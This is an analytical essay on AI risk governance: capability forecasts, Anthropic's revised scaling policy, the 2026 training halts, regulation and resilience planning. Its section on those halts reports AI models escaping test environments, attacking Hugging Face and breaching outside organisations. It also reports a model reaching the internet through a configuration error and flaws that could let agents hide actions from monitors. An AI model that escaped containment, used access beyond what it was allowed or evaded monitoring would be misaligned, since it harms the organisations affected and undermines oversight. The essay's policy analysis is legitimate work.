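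Companies have begun working out how to make the estimates. METR (2025) published a template framework with a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants at the third meeting of the signatories' taskforce discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. This might help a company whose own forecasters are too optimistic, but the dates are difficult to combine because each company defines its own tiers. For example, one company might estimate when hacking tools will "provide substantial uplift", while another estimates when they will work without human help.

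The public may see little of this. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, while OpenAI, for example, has published a summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI says it treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in the real world, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. A model can therefore move closer to the danger level after training, which is another reason for a buffer.

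Each company estimates when its own models will reach the next tier. That may be only a year or two away, so regulators can soon compare the estimate with the outcome and decide how much margin to ask for next time.

### Safeguards that cannot be ready in time

Some safeguards take so long to build that no buffer is large enough. In February 2026, Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds, for more serious weapons assistance and for automated AI research, within two years. People understood Anthropic's policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. RAND, an American research organisation, calls its highest security level SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. But in a report that Anthropic quoted, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible"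 and would probably require help from the national security community.

Suppose such protection would take five years to build (an invented figure). The buffer would have to be a factor of about 380 if capability doubled every seven months and about 33,000 if it doubled every four. With the 160-hour danger level from the earlier example, the trigger would have to fire at tasks of about 25 minutes in the first case and about 18 seconds in the second. Current models passed both levels long ago.

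Slower progress would not help much either. If the danger is two years away and capability is doubling every four months, there are six doublings left. A five-year project would be ready in time only if each doubling took at least ten months, which is slower than any of METR's estimates. The developer can therefore tell that the safeguard will be late without an accurate growth rate, as long as it knows that building the safeguard takes far longer than the plausible lead times.

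Anthropic could not have worked this out when it wrote its first policy, because it had deliberately left the safeguards for its higher levels mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models. No one can estimate M for an unspecified safeguard. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar gap at its Critical thresholds, where it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The length of that halt would depend on construction and on research, which is much harder to schedule.

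A developer in this position can stop for years, go ahead without the safeguard, or replace it with something achievable. Anthropic chose not to define its higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, because it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and in doing so dropped its promise to pause. It now publishes a roadmap of goals that it will grade in public, including "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems.

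The roadmap is more realistic than a requirement nobody can meet, but the missing safeguard is just as necessary. If the original assessment of the danger was right, models will still reach the threshold without adequate protection. This is a good reason to start the slowest work, especially work that depends on governments, before any trigger fires. Some research on protecting computer systems from foreign intelligence services could pass a low-regret screen, because better methods would be useful even if the feared capabilities came late. A national programme to bring every leading AI company up to SL5 would be much harder to justify that way.

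### The forecasts that remain

If people disagree about the arrival date because some expect progress to stall first, they can still accept the same trigger. If they disagree about how fast capability will grow as the danger approaches, they will want different buffers, such as 3.3 and 8. They can settle this by using the larger buffer, as long as neither side thinks early safeguards cost too much.

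The growth rate therefore still has to be forecast, but only for the months the safeguards take to build. Developers can update this forecast with every new model and tell within a year or so whether it was badly wrong. It is harder to get an unbiased forecast of building time, because the developer knows most about its own projects and may prefer an optimistic schedule. Outsiders can compare past schedules with actual completion dates, which is a good reason for companies to publish both.

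Developers also have to predict which danger will come first, because they cannot build every safeguard at once. In 2025 OpenAI gave biological testing priority over chemical testing because biological weapons could do more damage, a judgement about severity rather than timing. But the first Critical threshold one of its models reached was in hacking. A company that had put all its safeguard staff on biology would have been poorly prepared when Astra arrived.

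The Carnegie Endowment primer partly answers this by noting that many threats call for the same protections, especially strong security for model weights. A company that builds these first loses little if it guesses wrong about which threat is closest. But security against thieves does not stop customers from misusing a model through its ordinary interface, and filters on biology questions do not stop a model from finding software flaws. Before the first trigger fires, a company has to guess which danger is closest to decide which of these specialised safeguards to build.

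## Making sure the promised action follows

A timely trigger achieves nothing if the developer then carries on as before. A company that halts loses revenue and perhaps its lead, and the people who decide whether to halt usually work for the company that promised to do so. Anthropic has the longest record with such a promise. It published the first one in September 2023, acted on it in May 2025 and dropped its central part in February 2026.

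### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an if-then commitment. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, "scaling" being the industry's word for building larger and more capable models. Anthropic hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safety work as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy it.

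OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and governments turned the idea into a joint pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds and could change its approach if it explained the change publicly.

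The Seoul text has no escape clause, which is an exception for a company whose rivals go ahead anyway. METR, which helped to develop the idea of these policies, had proposed one in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces how Anthropic's own clause widened.

| Text | When the developer could go ahead without the full safeguards |
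|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Other developers pose an unacceptable risk, and the company has tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation |
| Anthropic's first version, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic's second version | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
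| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | The normal case for the strongest safeguards, unless other companies adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

The early clauses imposed obligations on companies that used them. Under METR's proposal, a company using the clause would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Under Anthropic's second version, the company would have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

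Under Version 3.0, Anthropic starts with modest safeguards, chiefly the ASL-3 protections already in place, and will raise them if competitors raise theirs. Previously, it started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Protection against theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments.

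### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewriting, had been arguing for it inside the company for about a year, partly out of concern for the honesty of the tests. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the old policy would have required a pause that could badly damage the company, with little benefit to the public if nobody else paused. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the capability or that safeguards were on schedule. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, though outsiders have only the company's account to rely on.

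In any if-then commitment, a stronger consequence makes the trigger more valuable if the tester is impartial, but it also gives a tester with a stake in the result more reason to find that the trigger has not fired. An escape clause does not solve this problem. Williams and Freund point out that a company relying on one would have an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the total risk, even when it added a lot.

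Karnofsky's second reason was that the safeguards for the next thresholds could not be ready in time. He thought an impossible target was worse than useless for motivating staff. They could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far off, but neither produced the urgency of the ASL-3 work.

He also expected rivals to keep going, and some companies close behind the leaders to see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Because the evidence of danger was ambiguous, he thought, the pause would look like a false alarm and might even help competitors raise money. He added that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of these policies, which he had expected to work mostly by shaping regulation.

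### What the old policy achieved

The best evidence for the policy is the defence against misuse for biological and chemical weapons. Besides research, filtering dangerous requests required engineers to build the filters into the products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption and made sure that partner companies ran the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved its present resistance to jailbreaks without something very similar to the policy, because the policy made the goal official and gave one senior officer the job of coordinating the work.

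Anthropic's published report on these safeguards had a similar effect. When someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues would object that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged changes that would be embarrassing to defend, though it did not forbid them.

Karnofsky is less sure about the policy's effect on security. It pushed Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal because they are so large. But he worries that this focus on weights drew attention away from ordinary security across the company. Even for the misuse filters, he is uncertain whether the result justified all the effort. His evidence also comes from inside the company, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without the policy.

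Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called a reasonable cost, but abandoned its commitment to pause when the requirements for the next level looked prohibitively expensive.

### The critics

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (1 April 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that it had still broken them. The second version of the policy let the company relax its safeguards after a rival had passed a threshold or come close, while under the third the company is willing to pass one first.

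The dispute is largely about what people had understood the policy to mean. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly rebuked a critic who doubted that the policy specified when Anthropic would pause. After the change, Hubinger replied that he had only meant that the policy made the conditions for pausing clear, and that he had never claimed they would stay the same.

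Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so Hubinger's reading fits the text. Habryka objects that nobody has committed to pausing under some condition if they can delete the condition as they get near it. The timing supports him, since Anthropic dropped the promise when it thought the next thresholds might be close. Karnofsky answers that people learn which commitments were mistakes only by trying to follow them, and that a rigid bad promise can force a company into the wrong action.

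Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept its promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought abandoning it was right, but said the company should face consequences for having made the promise. Those consequences matter because if a company can benefit from a promise for two years and then withdraw it with few consequences, others have less reason to believe the next one, including the promises in a treaty or an industry agreement.

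Williams and Freund started out hostile and ended up cautiously favourable. They compared three options for Anthropic: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise while using the escape clause, or dropping it and explaining why. They preferred the last. They also valued the new published risk reports, which cover models that the company uses only internally. Their reservations are that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades itself, and that outside review of a report is required only if the model is extremely capable and the report is heavily redacted. They add that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation.

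A company can be expected to keep a voluntary promise to halt development only while the halt costs less than breaking the promise would. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking it would cost $3 billion in lost trust and that each month of halted development costs $1 billion. The company then gains by keeping its word only if the halt lasts less than three months. It will wait if its safeguards are two months late, but it will be tempted to break the promise if they are five months late, as in the earlier example of a buffer planned for the wrong growth rate. A larger buffer also makes the promise easier to believe, because it shortens the halt that the company has promised to accept.

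### The halts of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect any leading company to slow down significantly because of such a policy. By the end of September, OpenAI had halted training twice and shelved a model, and Anthropic had suspended part of its training, in most cases after something had gone wrong.

| Halt | Duration | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training, summer | Two weeks for one kind of training, longer for its largest planned run | Models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face |
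| Anthropic, some training environments, August | Several weeks | Came after its models had breached outside organisations |
| OpenAI, training, September | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Poor results in internal safety tests |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributed the first halt to the escape and reported that OpenAI had moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the hold on its largest run ended on 28 August. A written threshold played some part that month, because OpenAI had also paused some internal work on Astra over doubts about the model's hacking ability. This narrower pause overlapped with the training halt, so it is hard to say how much the threshold would have achieved without the attack.

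Anthropic's suspension is a clearer case. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting outside hacking evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company paused even though Version 3.0 contained no promise to do so. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Pausing some environments for a few weeks probably doesn't meet that condition.

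The cause of the September halt was unclear at first. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the halt hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one incident, the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) later attributed the halt to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. On either account, OpenAI was reacting to its models' behaviour. After stopping, it said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

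OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company repaired the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October. The repairs may not have been complete. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that neither organisation had verified this.

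The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to an if-then commitment working as intended, because OpenAI acted on a test result before release. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the delay in November to needing more time to meet its safety criteria. Neither report identifies a published threshold that the model had crossed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the delay did not become a lasting stop.

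These halts show that companies will stop for danger they have seen. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop for danger predicted from tests, which if-then commitments are meant to cover. The halts were also short. If capabilities double every four months, a rival's capabilities grow only about 6% during an 11-day halt but more than double during a five-month one.

OpenAI has begun to turn the experience into rules. Three days before training resumed, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that airlines and nuclear operators must make. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was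 still writing the framework. If it adopts the rule, a lack of evidence would be enough to stop a training run, even without another escape.

Since then, Exame has reported that staff at both companies are finding unreleased models harder to control. Anthropic delayed a stage of early training to strengthen its safety measures and suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Neither company had announced a general halt by late November.

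### What the laws enforce

Legislators could increase the penalty for breaking a promise, but so far they have mostly required companies to write one. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the example above, where a month's halt cost $1 billion, the maximum fine would equal the cost of about 45 minutes of delay. A company would take the law more seriously than the fine alone suggests, because a court case would also damage its reputation.

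A developer in California can also revise its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute therefore makes it harder for a company to break a promise secretly, but still lets it weaken the promise openly. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing what the state can enforce.

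New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework. Legally requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may encourage them to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to violate.

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a specific action, because companies must act on risks that will soon be unacceptable. But companies define their own risk tiers, so they still have a lot of say in how great a danger must be before they have to act.

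Karnofsky thinks legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does. If he is right, the loss of Anthropic's pause promise matters beyond Anthropic, because it leaves lawmakers with one less practice to copy. Karnofsky instead expects that companies that adopt many affordable safeguards will give regulators more practices to make compulsory.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

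A regulator could avoid relying on promises by limiting development directly. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) asked what form the limit should take when the regulator knows less than the company and distrusts its judgement.

In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is certain which. A firm decides how far to develop it and cannot undo that development. Further development helps society if the technology is beneficial and hurts it if not. The firm takes bigger risks than society would like, perhaps because it keeps much of the profit and bears only some of the harm. If society's payoff from development level l in state θ (beneficial or harmful) is v(θ, l), the firm's is g(v(θ, l)), where g is increasing and convex, so large losses count for less to the firm. Both sides learn as development proceeds, and the firm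 learns at least as much as the regulator.

The firm's interests can differ from society's. Suppose that from the next step in development, society gains 1 if the technology is beneficial and loses 9 if it is harmful, while the firm gains 1 or loses 3 in the same cases.

| Firm's estimate that the technology is harmful | Firm's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.2 | −2.0 |
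| 20% | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 15% | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| 5% | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Whenever the firm wants to stop, society wants it to stop too. But when the firm's estimate lies between 10% and 25%, the firm wants to continue and society wants it to stop. A firm that starts at 20% and sees no disaster may reasonably lower its estimate to 15%, but it should still have stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and prove that it is the worst kind of learning for the regulator. They think it is natural for technologies whose harms come as rare catastrophes, because each year without a disaster is reassuring.

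They recommend an adaptive sandbox, in which the firm may develop freely and untaxed up to a limit but may not go past it. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows now, and raises or lowers the limit as evidence arrives. American drug trials work similarly, with a new medicine reaching more people only after each phase has gone well.

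The proof of the guarantee has two parts. First, the firm might know no more than the regulator, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator making the decisions itself. Second, the sandbox always does at least that well. If the firm reaches the limit, the outcome is the one the regulator would have chosen. If private information makes the firm stop earlier, a more cautious regulator with the same information would have stopped too.

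A tax lacks this guarantee. In the example, a tax of 0.6 on the next step would make the firm stop exactly when society wanted it to, at any estimate above 10%. But a firm that bore almost none of the harm would pay the tax and go ahead at an estimate of nearly 40%. To set the right tax, the regulator would need to know how reckless the firm was, while the limit works without that knowledge. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a small difference in caution can matter a lot. In one of their calculations, society's coefficient of risk aversion is 2, and the worst outcome under a simple tax levels off as the technology grows if the firm's coefficient is 1.6, but gets worse without bound if it is 1.4.

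They call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well whatever the firm knows and wants, and better in some cases. They show that if development comes in a finite number of steps, the adaptive sandbox is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. Under a rule that instead promises rewards for further development, the regulator would later be tempted to withdraw them so that doubtful firms would stop.

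In their sequel, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo assumed that people could learn by waiting as well as by developing the technology. The best rule then became a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period. The same kind of cap remains best if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. They thought society might still be some distance from needing any such policy, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm. They wrote this in the version dated 2 June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

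The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The regulator must be able to measure how far development has gone and enforce an absolute limit, which is difficult when a company can improve a model in private. The analysis also assumes a single firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that this firm can stand for several competing ones, but all of them would then be under the same regulator. If a foreign developer continues development, the limit no longer controls how far the technology goes, and they leave international coordination for later work.

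Under their result, a regulator need not predict what the firm will discover or how much risk it will tolerate, but still needs its own estimate of the chance that the technology is harmful, because that estimate determines where the limit starts. In the example, a regulator who puts the chance at 8% allows the next step, while one who puts it at 12% forbids it.

### Predicting what others will do

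A single company stopping is useful mainly if others then act, for example if rivals also stop or a government steps in. An if-then commitment therefore relies on a forecast of what others will do, even if its text mentions only models and safeguards.

Suppose a company's halt is worth 10 to the public if rivals match it and −4 if they don't, because less careful developers then take the lead. Carrying on is worth 0. With these invented figures, the halt is better on average if the probability that rivals match it is above 4/14, about 29%. Karnofsky evidently thinks the probability is much lower in today's conditions. Someone who expects one company's alarm to change minds might put it higher. The probability would not matter if a halt were worthwhile even without rivals matching it, for instance because it removed one source of danger. Some of the policy's critics believe that such a halt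 would be worthwhile.

Anthropic's record shows how such a forecast can fail. In 2023, it hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help. By February 2026, it had concluded that federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The halts that autumn gave governments a stronger signal than any test result had. President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but Condon reports that he then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

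A company can avoid predicting its rivals by promising to do whatever they do. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to try to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better and costs about the same. The company must then observe its rivals, which is hard because companies rarely know what protections their competitors have, and even more rarely what they are training. Such promises can also produce a stalemate, in which every company begins with modest safeguards, waits for the others to raise theirs, and keeps its promise without any safeguards improving.

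One developer has to act first, or a government has to make them all act at once. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them. Exame pointed out that his proposal did not commit any company to stop.

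## Choosing resilience measures and the deadline for them

Promises and limits protect the public only from developers who keep to them. If one company breaks its promise, or a company in another country never made one, somebody may still get hold of a dangerous model. Governments need resilience for that situation, because stronger hospitals, software and power grids protect people no matter who built the model.

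### From cause to recovery

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI model to a disaster into five stages. The table applies these stages to one of the paper's examples, a terrorist group that uses AI to attack essential infrastructure.

| Stage | What happens | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws | Not building the ability, or training the model to refuse |
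| Diffusion | The group gets access to the model | Releasing the model in steps, filtering requests |
| Use | The group attacks a power company | Avoidance: agreements to prosecute attackers abroad, closer watch for intruders |
| Initial harm | The power goes off | Defence: patching flaws with the help of AI, sharing warnings between companies |
| Impact | Hospitals and businesses stop working | Remedy: backup power, drills for restarting the grid, compensation |

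Measures at development and diffusion change the model or who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues call the other measures adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, which both cuts emissions and prepares towns for the warming that happens anyway. Defence and remedy clearly belong to resilience. Avoidance is closer to prevention, since checking who orders dangerous genetic material can stop an attack before it starts. But such checks work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none, so it makes sense to plan them alongside defence and remedy.

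The case for the later stages gets stronger as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing power, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A regulator trying to keep a particular ability scarce would have to supervise more developers, and smaller ones, every year.

Narayanan and Kapoor add in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request. Someone asking for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the request alone doesn't show which. They would put the main defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanning, browser warnings and staff training. This is convincing for fraud but less so for biological weapons, where the content of a request can be enough to justify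 refusing it.

Planners can compare the stages without forecasting the number of attempted attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers make 20 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs £1 billion. The expected loss is £2 billion a year. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate or the cost of a success would save £1 billion a year, and halving all three would cut the loss to £250 million. If attackers made only one attempt every five years, planners should still start with the cheapest halving. But it would save only £10 million a year, so planners need some idea of the number of attempts to know whether it is worth buying.

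The effects of the measures multiply like this only if the measures fail independently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when very many computers shared the same flaws. A backup system that runs the same software as the main system could fail in the same attack.

### Where extra money does more good

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention still dominates calculations about existential risk. But he argues that extra effort may now do more good if it goes into coordinating the response, because prevention will sometimes fail however good it is, and most existing work already concentrates on it.

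The claim about failure is easy to support. If prevention stopped 99% of serious attempts and there were 20 a year, the chance of at least one success within ten years would be about 87%. Mengesha says companies neglect the response because they bear the cost of keeping staff on standby or slowing their work, while the benefit goes to everyone. Without this explanation, people might suspect that the work is neglected because it achieves little.

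He does not calculate the return on either kind of spending, but the two can be roughly compared. Cutting either the probability of a disaster or the damage it does by a tenth cuts the expected loss by a tenth. Suppose another £100 million would cut the probability by 10% of its current value, or cut the damage by 20%. The money should then go to resilience whether the probability is 1% or 0.001%. People who disagree about the probability could agree on this choice, provided they agreed on what the money would achieve.

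The agreement does not hold for extinction, because resilience cannot reduce the damage once nobody is left. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction implies about 30 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. A 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million adds 1 million. Prevention that lowered both risks by 10% would save about 3.1 million expected lives, while resilience that cut deaths in the pandemic by 20% would save 200,000. On these figures, resilience saves more lives only if spending the same money on prevention would lower both risks by less than about 0.6%. If the chance of extinction were 0.001%, the same 20% cut in pandemic deaths would save nearly twice as many lives as the 10% cut in both risks.

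Mengesha's argument is therefore strong for catastrophes that people survive. When applied to spending meant to reduce every kind of catastrophe, it depends on the probabilities that forecasters disagree about most. It also requires that more money for prevention would now do little, but Mengesha thinks societies are probably investing too little in AI safety.

Mengesha's practical proposal, a Scenario Response Registry, avoids much of this difficulty. A public authority would keep a list of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but then fails to improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit, without having to agree on how likely each scenario was. Mengesha thinks a basic version needs only a set of scenarios,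 willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. A version that small should easily pass a low-regret screen.

A registry can still give false comfort. Mengesha warns that organisations may file plans they cannot carry out, and suggests that they post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. The authority also has to decide which scenarios to list, and participants will not have rehearsed for any it leaves out.

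### Who has a reason to pay

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments neglect resilience because it needs so many people to cooperate. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to work together, and hospitals, schools and small businesses have to change what they do. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast this with "extraordinary" interventions, such as stopping companies from releasing models. A president may be able to impose those alone, and many people find it satisfying that the burden falls on the companies whose products create the risk. But they think such restrictions are more onerous and less effective than resilience. They point out that nuclear non-proliferation could rely on controlling enriched uranium, while the techniques for building AI are already well known.

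*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026, RAND) gives governments a more selfish reason to invest. Jackson expects AI accidents to be a normal feature of complicated systems, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued about other technologies. The first country to develop advanced AI will therefore accumulate both benefits and accident damage over many years. A country that starts later but suffers less damage could end up ahead. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the first country's.

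Whether a 5% reduction in accident losses is enough depends on how large the losses are. Suppose each country gains 100 a year from AI and the winner starts five years earlier. If accidents cost the winner 98 a year, it keeps 2, while the runner-up loses 93.1 and keeps 6.9. The runner-up catches up about two years after it starts. If accidents cost the winner only 20 a year, it keeps 80 and the runner-up keeps 81, so catching up takes 400 years. The 5% must also be net of what the runner-up spends on resilience.

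Jackson's scenarios range from large net benefits to near-catastrophic damage short of extinction, and he recognises that resilience is a more important advantage in the worse ones. A finance minister can use the argument without knowing when advanced AI will arrive, but needs a view on whether the damage will come close to the gains. Jackson finds that the American and Chinese national strategies both mention managing AI risk, but neither treats doing so as a source of national advantage.

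The argument could also discourage cooperation. A government that sees resilience as an advantage may withhold what it knows about software flaws or has learned from accidents, which would defeat the purpose of Mengesha's registry. Jackson's worse scenarios give it a reason to share, because in them the damage from a rival's accident spreads across borders.

### The time available to prepare

Resilience measures have to be in place before many people can use the dangerous capability, so planning them still requires forecasting when that will happen. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available an "adaptation buffer", whereas the buffer in an if-then commitment is a gap between two levels of capability. The adaptation buffer begins when the most advanced models show, or people can clearly foresee, what attackers will soon be able to do, and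 it ends when models with that ability are widely available. Toner expects it to end fairly quickly, because the cost of matching a level of performance falls steeply once one developer has reached it.

Estimates of this lag vary. The Institute for Progress put the American lead over China at about eight months, which is a rough guide to wide availability because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their leading models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps between four and 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months.

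These averages combine many kinds of ability, and the lag in hacking seems to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared private and public benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four months, the true lag would be close to the Institute for Progress's eight months.

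The table gives the latest date a programme can start and still finish before the capability is widely available, measured from the day a leading closed model first shows it.

| Time needed to build | Latest start with an eight-month lag | Latest start with a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 months after | 1 month after |
| 6 months | 2 months after | 2 months before |
| 3 years | 28 months before | 32 months before |

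A six-month programme, such as an emergency campaign to update hospital software, may finish in time even if a government waits until it sees the capability, depending on which figure is used. A three-year programme started then would finish too late under either figure, by 28 or 32 months. Even with a 14-month gap, the longest that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, it would be 22 months late.

Waiting for an early test result would not give the government enough time. If capability doubles every four months, it would have to set the trigger for action at a capability level that leading models passed long ago. The same is true of the slowest safeguards at AI companies. The government would therefore need to begin immediately, and could justify this either by forecasting the danger more than two years ahead or by pointing to the programme's everyday benefits.

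Everyday benefits are the safer justification for a resilience programme where they are large enough, because work can then start without any agreement about AI. Securing the most important systems first can also make the programme less dependent on predicting when a dangerous capability will spread. If engineers secure equal parts of a country's essential systems each month over three years, they will have covered about 22% after eight months and 11% after four. A government that starts with hospitals and power will have protected the most important systems even if the capability spreads early.

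Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is better forecasting, including trials of how much models help people make biological weapons, so that preparation starts sooner. The other is to delay wide availability, for instance by keeping new models private for a while. She opposes trying to block access indefinitely, which she thinks would become steadily more intrusive and less effective. Delaying open releases by a year would extend an eight-month lag to 20 months, still 16 months short of the three years the programme takes.

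Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions would gain at most a few months, and conclude that resilience should be the urgent priority. But those extra months could let defenders finish a six-month software update. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time. Restricting access therefore works best alongside short resilience programmes, and does little for long ones unless they have already begun.

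A planner should also allow for a lag much shorter than the average. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company released it to researchers. Toner worries that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then be widely available from the day of the discovery, and only defences built beforehand would help.

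### How much resilience can do against each danger

The three kinds of catastrophe differ greatly in how much room they leave for defence and recovery. Loss of control has two rows because people might recover from some forms of it.

| Danger | Where resilience helps | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattack | Fixing flaws, limiting the spread, restoring services from backups | Poorly defended organisations and deaths during outages |
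| Mass-casualty misuse | Checking orders for materials, detecting outbreaks early, supplying vaccines and protective equipment | Deaths before the response takes effect |
| Partial or gradual loss of control | Protecting networks, keeping people in charge of critical decisions | Cases where people no longer have the power to intervene |
| Complete loss of control | Blocking some of the routes to it | Almost everything, if those blocks fail |

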